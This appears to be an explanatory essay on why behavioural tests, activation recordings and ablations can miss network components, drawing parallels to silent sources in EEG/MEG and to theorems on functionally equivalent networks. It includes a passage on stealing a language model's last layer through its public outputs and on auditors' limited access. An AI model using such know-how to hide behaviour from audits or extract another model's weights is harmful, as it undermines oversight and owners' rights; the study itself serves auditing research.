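# The limits of testing and probing a neural network for components that leave no trace in its output

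## What can be measured in a network, and what it means to leave no trace

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers start the weights at random values, then run an automatic procedure called training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the program does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The finished network often works, but training does not reveal what each part does. Some parts may do nothing. Others may matter only on inputs that nobody has tried, or may matter in the intact network but seem useless when an experimenter removes them. Anyone who wants to certify a network as safe, or just to understand it, therefore has to ask which parts the available measurements could have missed.

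### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds the products together (usually with a constant, the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces any other total with 0. The tutorial *Neuron Interpretation* gives an example in which a neuron receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The total is about 0.67, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neighbouring neuron receives the same values but has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is about −3.02 and its output is 0. The first neuron is said to fire on this input, while the second does not. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that an internal part produces on a given input. Activations change from input to input,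 while the weights of a trained network stay fixed.

Neurons come in layers, and each layer works on what earlier layers produced. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers communicate through a running list of numbers, the residual stream, with one such list for each token (a word or piece of a word). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a plain sum: the list that stands for the token at the start, plus the output of every layer so far. In symbols,

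h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the starting list and a_k and m_k are the contributions of layer k's two blocks. The first block consists of attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's. The second, the MLP block, is a bank of neurons that works on each token's stream separately.

A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and "writes" by adding a result to it. That result stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream may hold tens of thousands of numbers in a large model, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. So each head reads only some of the directions in the stream. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers, such as the first going up by one and the second going down by one.

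*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses "component" only for places where computation happens, such as a head, a neuron or a position in the residual stream. A broader definition is more useful here, in which a component is any part of a network that a researcher singles out for study, including a direction or a whole set of neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that networks do not divide neatly into neurons, heads or layers, because single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. A search confined to single neurons and heads could therefore miss something that they carry jointly.

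### Four kinds of access

At a minimum, an investigator can observe a network's outputs. In a behavioural test, or black-box test, the investigator chooses inputs and records the outputs, which gives a finite list of input-output pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on network internals, notes that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

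Recording activations also gives the investigator the network's internal numbers, which can be arranged in a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Investigators often use this table to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is in French, from the activations alone.

An intervention changes internal activations partway through a run, lets the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. An ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on another input.

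The last kind of access is to the weights. Anyone who has them and knows the network's architecture can compute every activation on any input and carry out any intervention, although the weights do not directly show how the network behaves.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides auditors' access a little differently, into black-box (queries and outputs), grey-box (some internal information, such as activations) and white-box (everything, including weights). It also describes an arrangement that lets an auditor run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights, which would be enough for all the measurements above.

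In practice outsiders have mostly had the first kind. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that external evaluators often could not examine any internals. This has begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes the company's plan for one of them, Goodfire, to "analyze model internals", but argues that the overall scheme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

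### Four ways to escape notice

A component leaves an output trace when some difference in the network's output depends on it. An investigator may find no trace for at least four reasons, which need different remedies.

A component is inert if removing it doesn't change the output on any input. It is dormant if removing it changes the output on some inputs, but not on any of those tested. Dormancy, unlike inertness, depends on which inputs have been tested, so a component can stop counting as dormant when more inputs are tested.

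Unread activity varies with the input, so recordings will show it, but it lies in directions that have no effect on later layers. A masked component contributes to the output, but removing it changes little because other parts compensate. The removal experiment therefore makes the component's contribution look smaller than it is.

Inert and dormant components are easy to confuse in real data. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) recorded neurons on a large and diverse collection of text and found that more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter model never fired. The recordings fit both explanations the paper allows, that the neurons can never fire or that they respond to patterns so rare that the collection contained none. A silent neuron can also become active again as training continues. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*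 (2024) found that a unit at zero across a batch of 8,192 tokens could come back into use later, though by step 50,000 of a million-step training run the network had effectively dropped the units it was not using.

### A network with six units

A network small enough to check by hand keeps these cases apart. It takes a single number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and passes it to six ReLU units. The output y is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight:

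y = 1·relu(x) + 1·relu(x − 2) + 0·relu(2x) + 1·relu(3x) − 1·relu(3x) + 100·relu(x − 0.99)

The units, in order, are A, B, C, D1, D2 and E. For any x below 0.99, the output y equals x exactly. A contributes x. B contributes nothing because x − 2 is negative. C has activation 2x, but its output weight is zero. D1 adds 3x and D2 subtracts it. E contributes nothing because x − 0.99 is negative. Above 0.99, E becomes active, and the output climbs from 0.99 to 2 as x goes from 0.99 to 1.

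Suppose an investigator happens to try only inputs below 0.99. The middle two columns of this table show the results of recordings and interventions on those inputs.

| Unit | Outputs only | Recorded activations | Interventions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Output follows x | x | Removal takes the output to 0 | Fires above 0, outgoing weight 1 |
| B | No trace | Always 0 | Removal changes nothing; forcing B to 1 adds 1 | Fires only above 2, out of range |
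| C | No trace | 2x | No setting of C changes anything | Outgoing weight 0 |
| D1, D2 | No trace | 3x each | Without D1 the output is −2x, without D2 it is 4x, without both it is x | Same incoming weight, opposite outgoing weights |
| E | A trace only if a test goes above 0.99 | Always 0 | Removal changes nothing; forcing E to 0.01 adds 1 | Fires above 0.99, outgoing weight 100 |

More behavioural tests on inputs between 0 and 1 can reveal E, but no number of them will reveal B, C or the D units. A random input has a 1% chance of being above 0.99, so a hundred of them all miss E with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes 299 to have a 95% chance of at least one above 0.99. Even then, someone summarising the results carelessly could overlook E, because it adds only 0.005 to the output on average, compared with 0.5 from A.

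The recordings are misleading if the investigator assumes that large activations are important. Ranked by activation size, D1 and D2 come first, C next and A last of the active units, although A alone accounts for the output. A probe could recover x perfectly from C, whose activation has no effect on the output. The recordings of B and E are identical columns of zeros.

Interventions can distinguish C from B and E, because forcing C to any value has no effect, while forcing B or E does. But they can't tell B from E, because an experimenter can force a unit to a value that no permitted input would produce. That requires comparing their thresholds (2 and 0.99), which are found in the weights, with the range of x.

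E is dormant on any set of tests that stays below 0.99. B is inert, given that x never exceeds 1. If the network could receive x = 3, B would contribute 1, so "no input at all" has to mean no input that the network can receive. C is unread and therefore also inert. Neither D unit is inert by itself, since removing either one changes the output a great deal, but the pair is inert because their activations always rise and fall together and the output depends only on the difference between them. The pair's activity therefore lies in a null space, the set of changes to a system's internal state that do not affect a given measurement or later layer. A search for outgoing weights of zero would find C but miss the D pair.

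None of the six units is masked, because no unit's activation changes when another is removed. Adding a seventh unit in a later layer, F = relu(x − A) with outgoing weight 1, would mask A. While A is working, F is always 0. If A is removed, F becomes x and the output stays the same, so ablation makes the one useful unit look useless. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes similar cases in language models, in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other parts took over its function.

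### What a full copy of the weights gives

The weights column has an entry for every unit because a full copy of the weights includes every number that plays a part in the computation. The open questions are what those numbers do and how much computation it takes to find out. This is easy in the toy network, where each of the six units receives x directly, so its threshold shows where it fires. In a deep network, a unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, and to learn whether it can ever fire, someone has to work out which combinations those layers can produce. A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2^n patterns of firing and not firing. Trying every input is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. Quanta Magazine compares a language model's weights and activations to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every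 neuron, and adds that all these numbers "don't add up to an explanation".

A brain cannot be read in this way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that no method had yet recorded more than 90% of any organism's neurons at once with single-spike resolution. Mapping the wiring means fixing and slicing the brain after death, and the resulting electron microscope images contain little of the molecular detail that determines the strength of each connection. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who works on artificial networks, says that even a complete map of a brain's connections would lack their weights, including whether a given connection excites or inhibits, and that a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. An artificial network can be run again with exactly the same neurons.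 In a brain, the measurement needed to settle a question may never have been recorded, and some patterns of activity may produce no signal at all in sensors outside the head.

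## Hidden sources in brain recordings made from outside the head

Researchers usually have to measure the moment-to-moment activity of a living human brain through the skull. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage differences between electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic field a short distance outside the head. Both methods track electric currents in neurons to within milliseconds, but their signals are faint. *The Unique Determination of Neuronal Currents in the Brain via Magnetoencephalography* (Fokas, Kurylev and Marinakis, 2004) puts the magnetic signals at 50 to 500 femtotesla, around a billionth of the earth's field.

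A single neuron's signal is far too weak to detect from outside the head. In *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*, Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues (2026) put the current that one neuron produces when it receives a signal at about 20 femtoampere-metres, and a response visible at the scalp at about 10 nanoampere-metres. Such a response therefore requires at least half a million of these currents, flowing at the same time and in roughly the same direction. The sensors measure sums over large populations of neurons, and different populations can produce the same sum.

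### From currents to readings and back

Someone who knows the currents inside a head can use physics to predict the sensor readings. This is called the forward problem. Researchers and doctors need to solve the inverse problem, which is to work out the currents from the readings.

The forward problem has a simple form. Divide the brain into many small places, list the strength of the current at each place as j, and list the sensor readings as d. Doubling a current doubles its effect on every sensor, and the effects of separate currents add up, so

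d = Lj

where L is a table of numbers with a row for each sensor and a column for each source. Each entry gives the response of one sensor to one unit of current at one place.

A silent source is a pattern of currents h, not zero everywhere, for which Lh = 0. Wendel, Väisänen and colleagues (2009), in *EEG/MEG Source Imaging*, give a short proof that silent sources are the only reason different currents can produce the same readings. Suppose that two different currents, j₁ and j₂, both produce the readings d. Then L(j₁ − j₂) = d − d = 0, so the difference between them is silent. Conversely, if h is silent, then L(j₁ + h) = d + 0 = d, so j₁ + h fits the readings as well as j₁ does. The same is true of j₁ plus any multiple of h, so a single silent source gives the inverse problem infinitely many solutions.

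Given the proof, we can still infer that the currents differed if the noise-free readings differ, but we can't tell from identical readings whether the currents were the same.

In 1853, before either instrument existed, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz showed that measurements outside a conducting body do not uniquely determine the currents inside it. Researchers first recorded EEG from a human scalp in the 1920s. Gross, Junghöfer and Wolters (2021), in *Bioelectromagnetism in Human Brain Research*, trace the modern problem to Helmholtz, as do Fokas and colleagues.

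### Three sources and two sensors

A small example shows what goes wrong. Let

L = [1 1 0; 0 1 1]

with the semicolon separating the rows. One sensor reads the sum of sources 1 and 2, and the other reads the sum of sources 2 and 3. Suppose the readings are 3 and 1. The currents (2, 1, 0) fit, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 0 = 1. So do the currents (3, 0, 1). They differ by (1, −1, 1), which is silent because each sensor adds a 1 to a −1.

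Every solution has the form (2 + t, 1 − t, t), where t can be any number. The readings therefore can't determine the strength of any one source, but they do determine some combinations of strengths. For example, source 1 exceeds source 3 by 2 in every solution.

A common way to choose among the solutions is the minimum-norm estimate, which takes the one whose squared currents have the smallest sum. Here that sum is

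(2 + t)² + (1 − t)² + t² = 5 + 2t + 3t²

which is smallest at t = −1/3. The estimate is (5/3, 4/3, −1/3). The general formula in Nurminen, Zhdanov and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of spatial sampling on the resolution of the magnetostatic inverse problem*, which is Lᵀ(LLᵀ)⁻¹d in the notation used here, gives the same answer.

This estimate matches neither of the two original patterns. If the true currents were (2, 1, 0), the estimate shows a small backward current at source 3, where there was none. The pattern (2, 1, 0) equals the estimate plus one third of the silent pattern, and (3, 0, 1) equals the estimate plus four thirds of it. Adding any amount of the silent pattern to the estimate makes the sum of squares larger without improving the fit, so the silent part of a minimum-norm estimate is always zero, whatever the brain was doing.

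Testing the method on one source at a time could easily miss this. If only source 1 is active, with strength 1, the estimate is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3), which is blurred but peaks at source 1. The estimate also peaks at the correct source when only source 2 or only source 3 is active. But if sources 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, both sensors read 1 and the estimate is (1/3, 2/3, 1/3). This peaks at source 2, which is inactive but would have produced the same readings on its own.

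In *The Neuroelectromagnetic Inverse Problem and the Zero Dipole Localization Error*, Grave de Peralta, Hauk and Gonzalez (2009) criticized methods promoted for their perfect accuracy on single sources. They built a very simple method with that property and applied it to a model with two sensors and four source points. When several real sources were active, spurious sources ruined the reconstruction. They called perfect localization of single sources "trivial and largely uninformative".

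### Why more and better sensors are only a partial cure

The example has a silent source because it has fewer sensors than sources, and real recordings have the same shortage on a larger scale. Nurminen and colleagues modelled one person's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, with 7,498 sources. A widely used MEG scanner has 306 channels, which leaves at least 7,192 independent silent patterns.

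Extra sensors help only if they respond to a pattern of activity that the existing sensors miss. In the small example, adding a third sensor that reads only source 3 makes it possible to work out the activity of all three sources. A third sensor that reads source 1 plus twice source 2 plus source 3 adds nothing, because its reading always equals the sum of the other two sensors' readings.

Noise causes a different problem. If the useless third sensor weighted source 3 by 1.001 instead of 1, the solution would be unique on paper. But the currents (2, 1, 0) would give a third reading of 4.000 and (3, 0, 1) would give 4.001, so an error of one part in four thousand would be enough to turn one answer into the other. With noise, a nearly silent source is almost as hard to detect as a silent one.

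Real heads have many nearly silent patterns, because fine spatial detail in the field fades quickly with distance. *Vector-valued Spline Method for the Spherical Multiple-shell Electro-magnetoencephalography Problem* (Leweke, Hauk and Michel, 2021) shows that the amplification of errors grows exponentially as a reconstruction tries to recover finer detail. This limits the benefit of adding more sensors. Wendel and colleagues put the useful limit for EEG at roughly 128 electrodes, while *Electric Field Encephalography as a Tool for Functional Brain Research* puts it at about 500 sensors for either method. The limit depends on noise, so quieter sensors or averaging over many repetitions can raise it.

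Some currents in the brain produce no signal outside the head, so better measurements there cannot reveal them. Nurminen and colleagues note that the inverse problem, inferring the currents from the field they produce, would have no unique solution even if an investigator could measure the field perfectly at every point outside the head.

### Currents that perfect sensors would miss

The standard example of a source hidden from MEG is a radial current, one that points straight towards or away from the centre of a spherical head. It produces no magnetic field outside the head. Researchers usually cite Jukka Sarvas's 1987 paper on the mathematics of MEG for this result. The current drives a return flow through the surrounding tissue, and the whole arrangement is symmetric about the line from the centre through the source. Because of this symmetry, any magnetic field outside would have to run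 in circles around that line. By Ampère's law, such a field needs a net current through the circle, and there is none because no current leaves the head. The review *Biomagnetism* notes that, in a spherical head, one can therefore add a radial source to any solution and still fit the data.

Real heads are not spheres, so radial currents do produce some magnetic field outside the head, though Gross and colleagues describe it as almost unmeasurable. Many of the relevant neurons are perpendicular to the surface of the cortex, so those on the crest of a fold are close to radial, while those in the walls of a groove lie roughly parallel to the scalp and show up well in recordings.

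EEG can register radial currents but misses closed loops. A simple form of the equation for the voltage V inside the head is

∇·(σ∇V) = ∇·J

where σ is the conductivity of the tissue and J is the current that neurons generate. The right-hand side, the divergence of J, measures how much more current leaves each point than enters it. A current that runs round a closed loop has no point where it starts or stops, so its divergence is zero everywhere and it creates no voltage. Grave de Peralta Menendez and Gonzalez Andino (2015), in *Electrical Neuroimaging with Irrotational Sources*, show that this holds well beyond idealized heads, including in tissue that conducts differently from place to place and in different directions.

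EEG and MEG can also miss neural activity when the currents it produces cancel out. Two equal and opposite currents at the same spot cancel completely, and two that are close together nearly cancel. EEG and MEG work because the neurons in much of the cortex are parallel, so their currents add up. Gross and colleagues point out that neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, deep structures involved in memory and emotion, often have no preferred orientation. A lot of activity there can therefore produce little net current for a distant sensor to detect.

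### How much of the current the readings determine

Fokas and colleagues worked out exactly what perfect MEG could recover in a spherical head. They describe the current by three functions of position. One gives the radial part, and the other two, F and G, together give the part parallel to the surface. They proved that the magnetic field outside the head does not depend on the radial part or on G, so changing either one would not change any reading.

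Even F comes through only partly. Split it into patterns over the sphere, from coarse to fine, labelled by a whole number ℓ (which rises as the pattern gets finer) and a second index m. Each pattern has a profile f(ρ), which describes how its strength varies with the distance ρ from the centre, where the surface of the head is at ρ = 1. The measurements give one number c for each pattern, and the theorem ties it to the profile by

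ℓ ∫₀¹ ρ^(ℓ+1) f(ρ) dρ = (2ℓ + 1) c

So MEG gives only one weighted average over depth for each pattern, and infinitely many profiles share that average. If a thin layer of activity moves to half its distance from the centre, for example, the average stays the same if f becomes 2^(ℓ+1) times as strong, which is a factor of 4 for the coarsest pattern (ℓ = 1) and 64 for ℓ = 5. The weights also explain why deep sources are hard to find even when they are not silent.

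*On the non-uniqueness of the inverse problem associated with electroencephalography* reports a matching result for EEG in a spherical head. The scalp voltages depend on two of the three functions in a similar description of the current, and MEG records exactly the one that EEG misses. The EEG problem also reduces to recovering moments, which are weighted averages of this kind. *Electroencephalography and Magnetoencephalography* (Dassios and Fokas, 2020) has a chapter on "definitive nonuniqueness results" for both instruments.

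### What restores a unique answer

EEG and MEG have different blind spots, so using both detects many sources that one alone would miss. Leweke and colleagues conclude that only the combination can give a comprehensive picture of the current. Some patterns are still silent to both, such as a spherical layer of neurons, centred in a spherical head, that all drive current outwards with equal strength. MEG misses these currents because they are radial. EEG misses them because it measures voltage differences and, by symmetry, every point on the scalp has the same voltage.

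Researchers usually deal with this by assuming something about the sources, such as that only a few small spots are active, that all the current flows in the cortex at right angles to its surface, or that the total current is as small as possible. With the right assumption the answer can be unique and correct. In the three-source example, an anatomical scan that rules out any current at source 3 leaves (2, 1, 0) as the only solution.

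*A uniqueness theorem in potential theory with implications for tomography-assisted inversion* (2017) supports this use of anatomy. It proves that, for a large class of arrangements, measurements over a surface are enough to separate the signals from different regions if the possible source regions are already known. What happens within each region remains uncertain, and the theorem does not apply if the assumed regions are wrong.

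These assumptions can be hard to spot in the finished image. When Fokas and colleagues require the current with the least energy, their formula sets the radial part and G to zero everywhere, so a reader can't infer anything about the brain from the absence of radial current in the result. Leweke and colleagues similarly criticize several established methods for ignoring what mathematicians know about the null space, which leaves users unable to separate what the data determine from what the method filled in.

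The third option is to measure from inside the head. In stereotactic EEG, surgeons insert thin electrodes deep into the brain, which adds rows to L for sensors that detect currents the outside sensors miss. Phillips and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with complication rates of 0.9% to 1.7%. Doctors use the procedure only when medically necessary, mostly in patients whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs, and the electrodes sample only the regions the doctors suspect.

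### A check against implanted electrodes

Such patients make it possible to test estimates made from outside the head. Afnan, Fratello and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG*, studied nine people with epilepsy who had MEG and implanted-electrode recordings taken at the same time. An expert marked epileptic spikes (brief abnormal discharges) in the MEG recordings. The researchers estimated the sources of each patient's averaged spike, calculated what every implanted contact should have recorded given those sources, and compared these predictions with the real recordings.

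The predicted peak was a median of 15.6 mm from the true one, with a median absolute deviation of 12.1 mm. The error was below 30 mm in eight of the nine patients. It tended to grow with depth, and was only 3.5 mm in one patient whose spikes arose near the surface. In another patient, activity was strongest in a deep region beside the hippocampus, but the estimate placed the peak 28.3 mm away, at a shallower contact. The electrodes showed that this spike had begun deeper still, about 40 milliseconds before that peak. The MEG sensors detected it only once it also involved shallower tissue.

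Estimates of ordinary background activity did less well. Maps of its strength had a median correlation of 0.35 with the maps from the electrodes. For maps of which regions fluctuate together, the median correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.37, depending on the measure of connection.

These figures are useful for activity that MEG can detect, but they do not measure how much it misses. The expert chose the spikes from the MEG recordings, so the comparison excluded any discharge that did not show up in them. The implants also covered only part of each brain. In one patient, MEG placed the strongest background rhythm on the left side, where there were no electrodes to confirm it.

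### How far the comparison with neural networks goes

A matrix inside a neural network can have a null space for the same reason that L does. Both add up internal quantities with fixed weights, currents for L and activations for the network's matrix. Any such measurement has a null space when it returns fewer independent numbers than it takes in.

However, someone with full access to a network can record every activation. This replaces L with a matrix that returns each number unchanged, so the only silent pattern is zero. Incomplete recordings would again leave some patterns undetected. In brain recordings, L is also an estimate that depends on the tissues of a particular head. Wendel and colleagues recount that researchers first took the brain to conduct 80 times as well as the skull, but later measurements gave ratios of 15 and even 4.

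"Silent" also means something different in the two cases. A radial current on the crest of a fold may be silent to MEG and still help to move a hand, because it affects other neurons. Better access to the brain can make such a current detectable. Unread activity in a network is silent to the network's own later layers, and recording more of the activity does not change that.

Investigators limited to behavioural tests are closer to the brain researcher's position, because they may have to choose among many different internal structures that fit everything they have observed. But they can't find those alternatives by taking a known solution and adding a pattern that doesn't affect the output, because a network's outputs don't generally depend on its weights in the additive way that sensor readings depend on currents.

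## Different networks that give the same outputs

Suppose an investigator could try every possible input and record every output exactly. The record would include the effect of every dormant component, and the investigator would know the network's function, meaning which output goes with each input.

Different networks can compute the same function. Mathematicians call such networks functionally equivalent, and no behavioural test can distinguish them. How much perfect testing can reveal about a network's components therefore depends on how much functionally equivalent networks can differ inside.

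### Changes that leave every output the same

Take a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) that computes

y = 2·tanh(3x + 1)

The unit multiplies x by 3, adds a bias of 1 and applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Its outgoing weight is 2. Each of these changes gives a different network with the same function:

| Change | New network |
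|---|---|
| Flip the unit's signs | y = −2·tanh(−3x − 1) |
| Split the unit in two | y = 0.5·tanh(3x + 1) + 1.5·tanh(3x + 1) |
| Add a unit that nothing reads | y = 2·tanh(3x + 1) + 0·tanh(7x) |
| Add a cancelling pair | y = 2·tanh(3x + 1) + 4·tanh(5x) − 4·tanh(5x) |

The sign flip works because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). ReLU lacks this symmetry, but relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for any positive c, so an engineer can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the output either. Ten tanh units in a layer allow 10! × 2^10 combinations of orderings and signs, or about 3.7 billion versions of one network.

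*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) separates reordering, sign flips and rescaling, which keep the architecture fixed, from equivalences between different architectures. Those three changes are harmless here because the same units still serve the same functions. The last two rows of the table are more worrying because the added units can compute anything from the input, and there can be any number of them.

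### Sussmann's theorem

A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output compute the same function, then reordering hidden units and flipping signs turns one into the other.

This is because different tanh units can't cancel each other, which is easiest to see with one input. Suppose some units, each multiplied by a nonzero outgoing weight, add up to a constant. We can flip signs so that every incoming weight w is positive, and merge any units that have the same w and the same bias b. If x takes complex values, tanh(wx + b) goes to infinity at certain points, and the closest to the real line are π/(2w) directly above and below x = −b/w. The unit with the largest w has the closest such points. No other unit goes to infinity at the same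 points, since any unit with the same w has a different b. Nothing can cancel that infinity, so the units can't add up to a constant. If two networks have the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a sum of this kind, so every unit in one minimal network must have a match in the other.

A network of this type can fail to be minimal in only three ways. It may have a unit with an outgoing weight of zero. It may have a unit whose incoming weights are all zero, so that its activation is constant and its contribution could be added to the output's bias. Or it may have two units whose incoming weights and biases are the same, or exactly opposite, so that one unit could replace both. A cancelling pair is an extreme case of the third, in which the two units' contributions sum to zero and both can be removed.

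The theorem applies only to minimal networks, which have no inert parts or duplicate units. Someone who knew all of a network's outputs could in principle work out the smallest network that produces them. If the real network is a one-layer tanh network, they could be sure that it contains a match for each unit in the smallest one. They could not put an upper limit on what else the real network contains.

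### Deeper networks and other kinds of unit

*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extended the result in 1993 to tanh networks with many layers. It requires that no weight or bias is zero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Randomly chosen weights satisfy these conditions with probability 1. But the conditions again exclude unread units, whose outgoing weights are zero, and duplicate units, whose biases are equal. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) summarized the earlier literature as showing that, under conditions of this sort, the function determines the network up to symmetries.

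Those conditions are stricter than they need to be. Two papers found the exact conditions for networks whose units apply a polynomial and have no biases. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that with one hidden layer, and almost any polynomial of high enough degree, the outputs determine the weights up to reordering if and only if the network has no inactive or redundant units. A unit is inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if another unit in its layer has the same nonzero incoming weights. The result for deeper networks relied on a conjecture, which Chang and Hendi (2026) proved two months later in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*. As with tanh, the key step is showing that different units can't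 cancel each other out.

Chang and Hendi's theorem requires a degree of 10D² − 9D + 4, where D is the largest width among the input and hidden layers. For a width of ten, the degree is 914, and nobody builds such networks. Still, the theorem describes a setting in which unused and duplicated units are the only obstacle to determining the weights from the outputs.

ReLU networks are less tidy. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that nearly every ReLU architecture has some weights that the outputs fix up to reordering and rescaling. It also constructs networks from which nobody could remove a single neuron, but whose weights can still vary continuously, beyond mere rescaling, without affecting any output. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives two equivalent networks of different depth. A simple pair of this kind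 is

relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

Two different networks can both output 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. One has two hidden layers of one unit each, and the other has a single hidden layer of two units. Every unit in both networks affects the output, yet no one can tell from the outputs whether the second unit works on the first unit's result or directly on x.

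It can be hard to check whether two networks always give the same outputs, even when both sets of weights are known. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives an efficient method for one class of three-layer networks, but cites evidence from complexity theory that checking much broader classes may be intractable.

### States that inputs can't reach or outputs can't show

Engineers had already solved a cleaner version of this problem. In the early 1960s Rudolf Kalman studied linear dynamical systems, in which a list of internal numbers x changes over time in response to inputs u and produces outputs y:

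x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t

y_t = C·x_t

If the system starts with every internal number at zero, then

y_t = CB·u_(t−1) + CAB·u_(t−2) + CA²B·u_(t−3) + …

so experiments on inputs and outputs can reveal the products CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, but nothing else about A, B and C.

Four memory cells, p, q, r and s, all start at zero. At each step, p and q store the latest input, while r and s halve their values. The output is p + r. In Kalman's terms, a cell is reachable if inputs can change it, and observable if a change in it eventually changes the output.

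| Cell | Reachable | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes |
| q | yes | no |
| r | no | yes |
| s | no | no |

The output is always the previous input, and p alone accounts for it. Kalman proved that a suitable change of coordinates splits the state of any linear system into four parts like these, and that input-output data depend only on the part that is both reachable and observable.

The six-unit network from the first section had similar units. Cell q is like unit C, whose output nothing else in the network used, and cell r is like unit B, which no permitted input could activate.

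Even the part of a linear system that Kalman's theorem identifies is determined only up to an invertible change of coordinates. Tanh networks allow much less freedom, because tanh acts on each unit separately, so mixing two units' activations usually changes the result. *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks* (Helmke and Williamson, 1992) uses the theory of linear systems to determine when the weights of a one-hidden-layer network are unique. *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (Albertini and Sontag, 1993) shows that, under weak conditions, input-output measurements identify the weights of networks with feedback.

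*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes a version for systems that need not be linear. The construction keeps only the states that inputs can reach, and merges any two states that would give the same outputs after every possible sequence of further inputs. Two systems with the same complete behaviour always yield the same merged structure, and the merging discards everything else about how they work.

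### What an outsider can steal from a language model

These limits also apply to people who try to copy a commercial model through its public interface. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover the last layer of a language model this way. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains why the attack works and why it doesn't recover earlier layers.

The last layer multiplies g, the final hidden list of h numbers, by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be tens of thousands of scores, but they vary in only h independent ways because they all come from the same h numbers. An attacker who collects enough outputs can find h and then work out W up to a change of coordinates. Most models also rescale g to a fixed length just before the last layer, which narrows the ambiguity to a rotation. The attacker can't determine that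 rotation from the outputs, because rotating g and applying the opposite rotation to W leaves every score the same.

The attack can underestimate even the length of a network's hidden list. For GPT-2 Small, it returned 757 instead of 768. Khilar reproduced this underestimate in a toy model by confining the model's activations to fewer directions than its nominal width.

The outputs determine much less about the layers before the last one. Khilar built a toy block whose hidden list had 64 numbers but whose inputs varied in only 8 directions. The block's first matrix had 32 × 64 = 2,048 weights, and 1,792 of these (87.5%) amount to free choices about how the block would respond in the other 56 directions, which no input used. Large changes to them altered the outputs by about 10^−14, which is rounding error. Khilar also widened the block from 32 units to 34 by adding a pair of units that cancel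 each other out, and this had no effect on the outputs either.

The 87.5% depends on the toy model's dimensions, and Khilar leaves realistic architectures as an open problem. But the cause applies to neural networks in general. If the inputs never move the activations in some direction, the outputs can't show what the network would do if something else moved them that way.

### How many test inputs fix a function

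Nobody can try every input. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Finite Probes Suffice* whether a limited number could be enough. Their "probes" are test inputs, not the classifiers called probes elsewhere in this subject.

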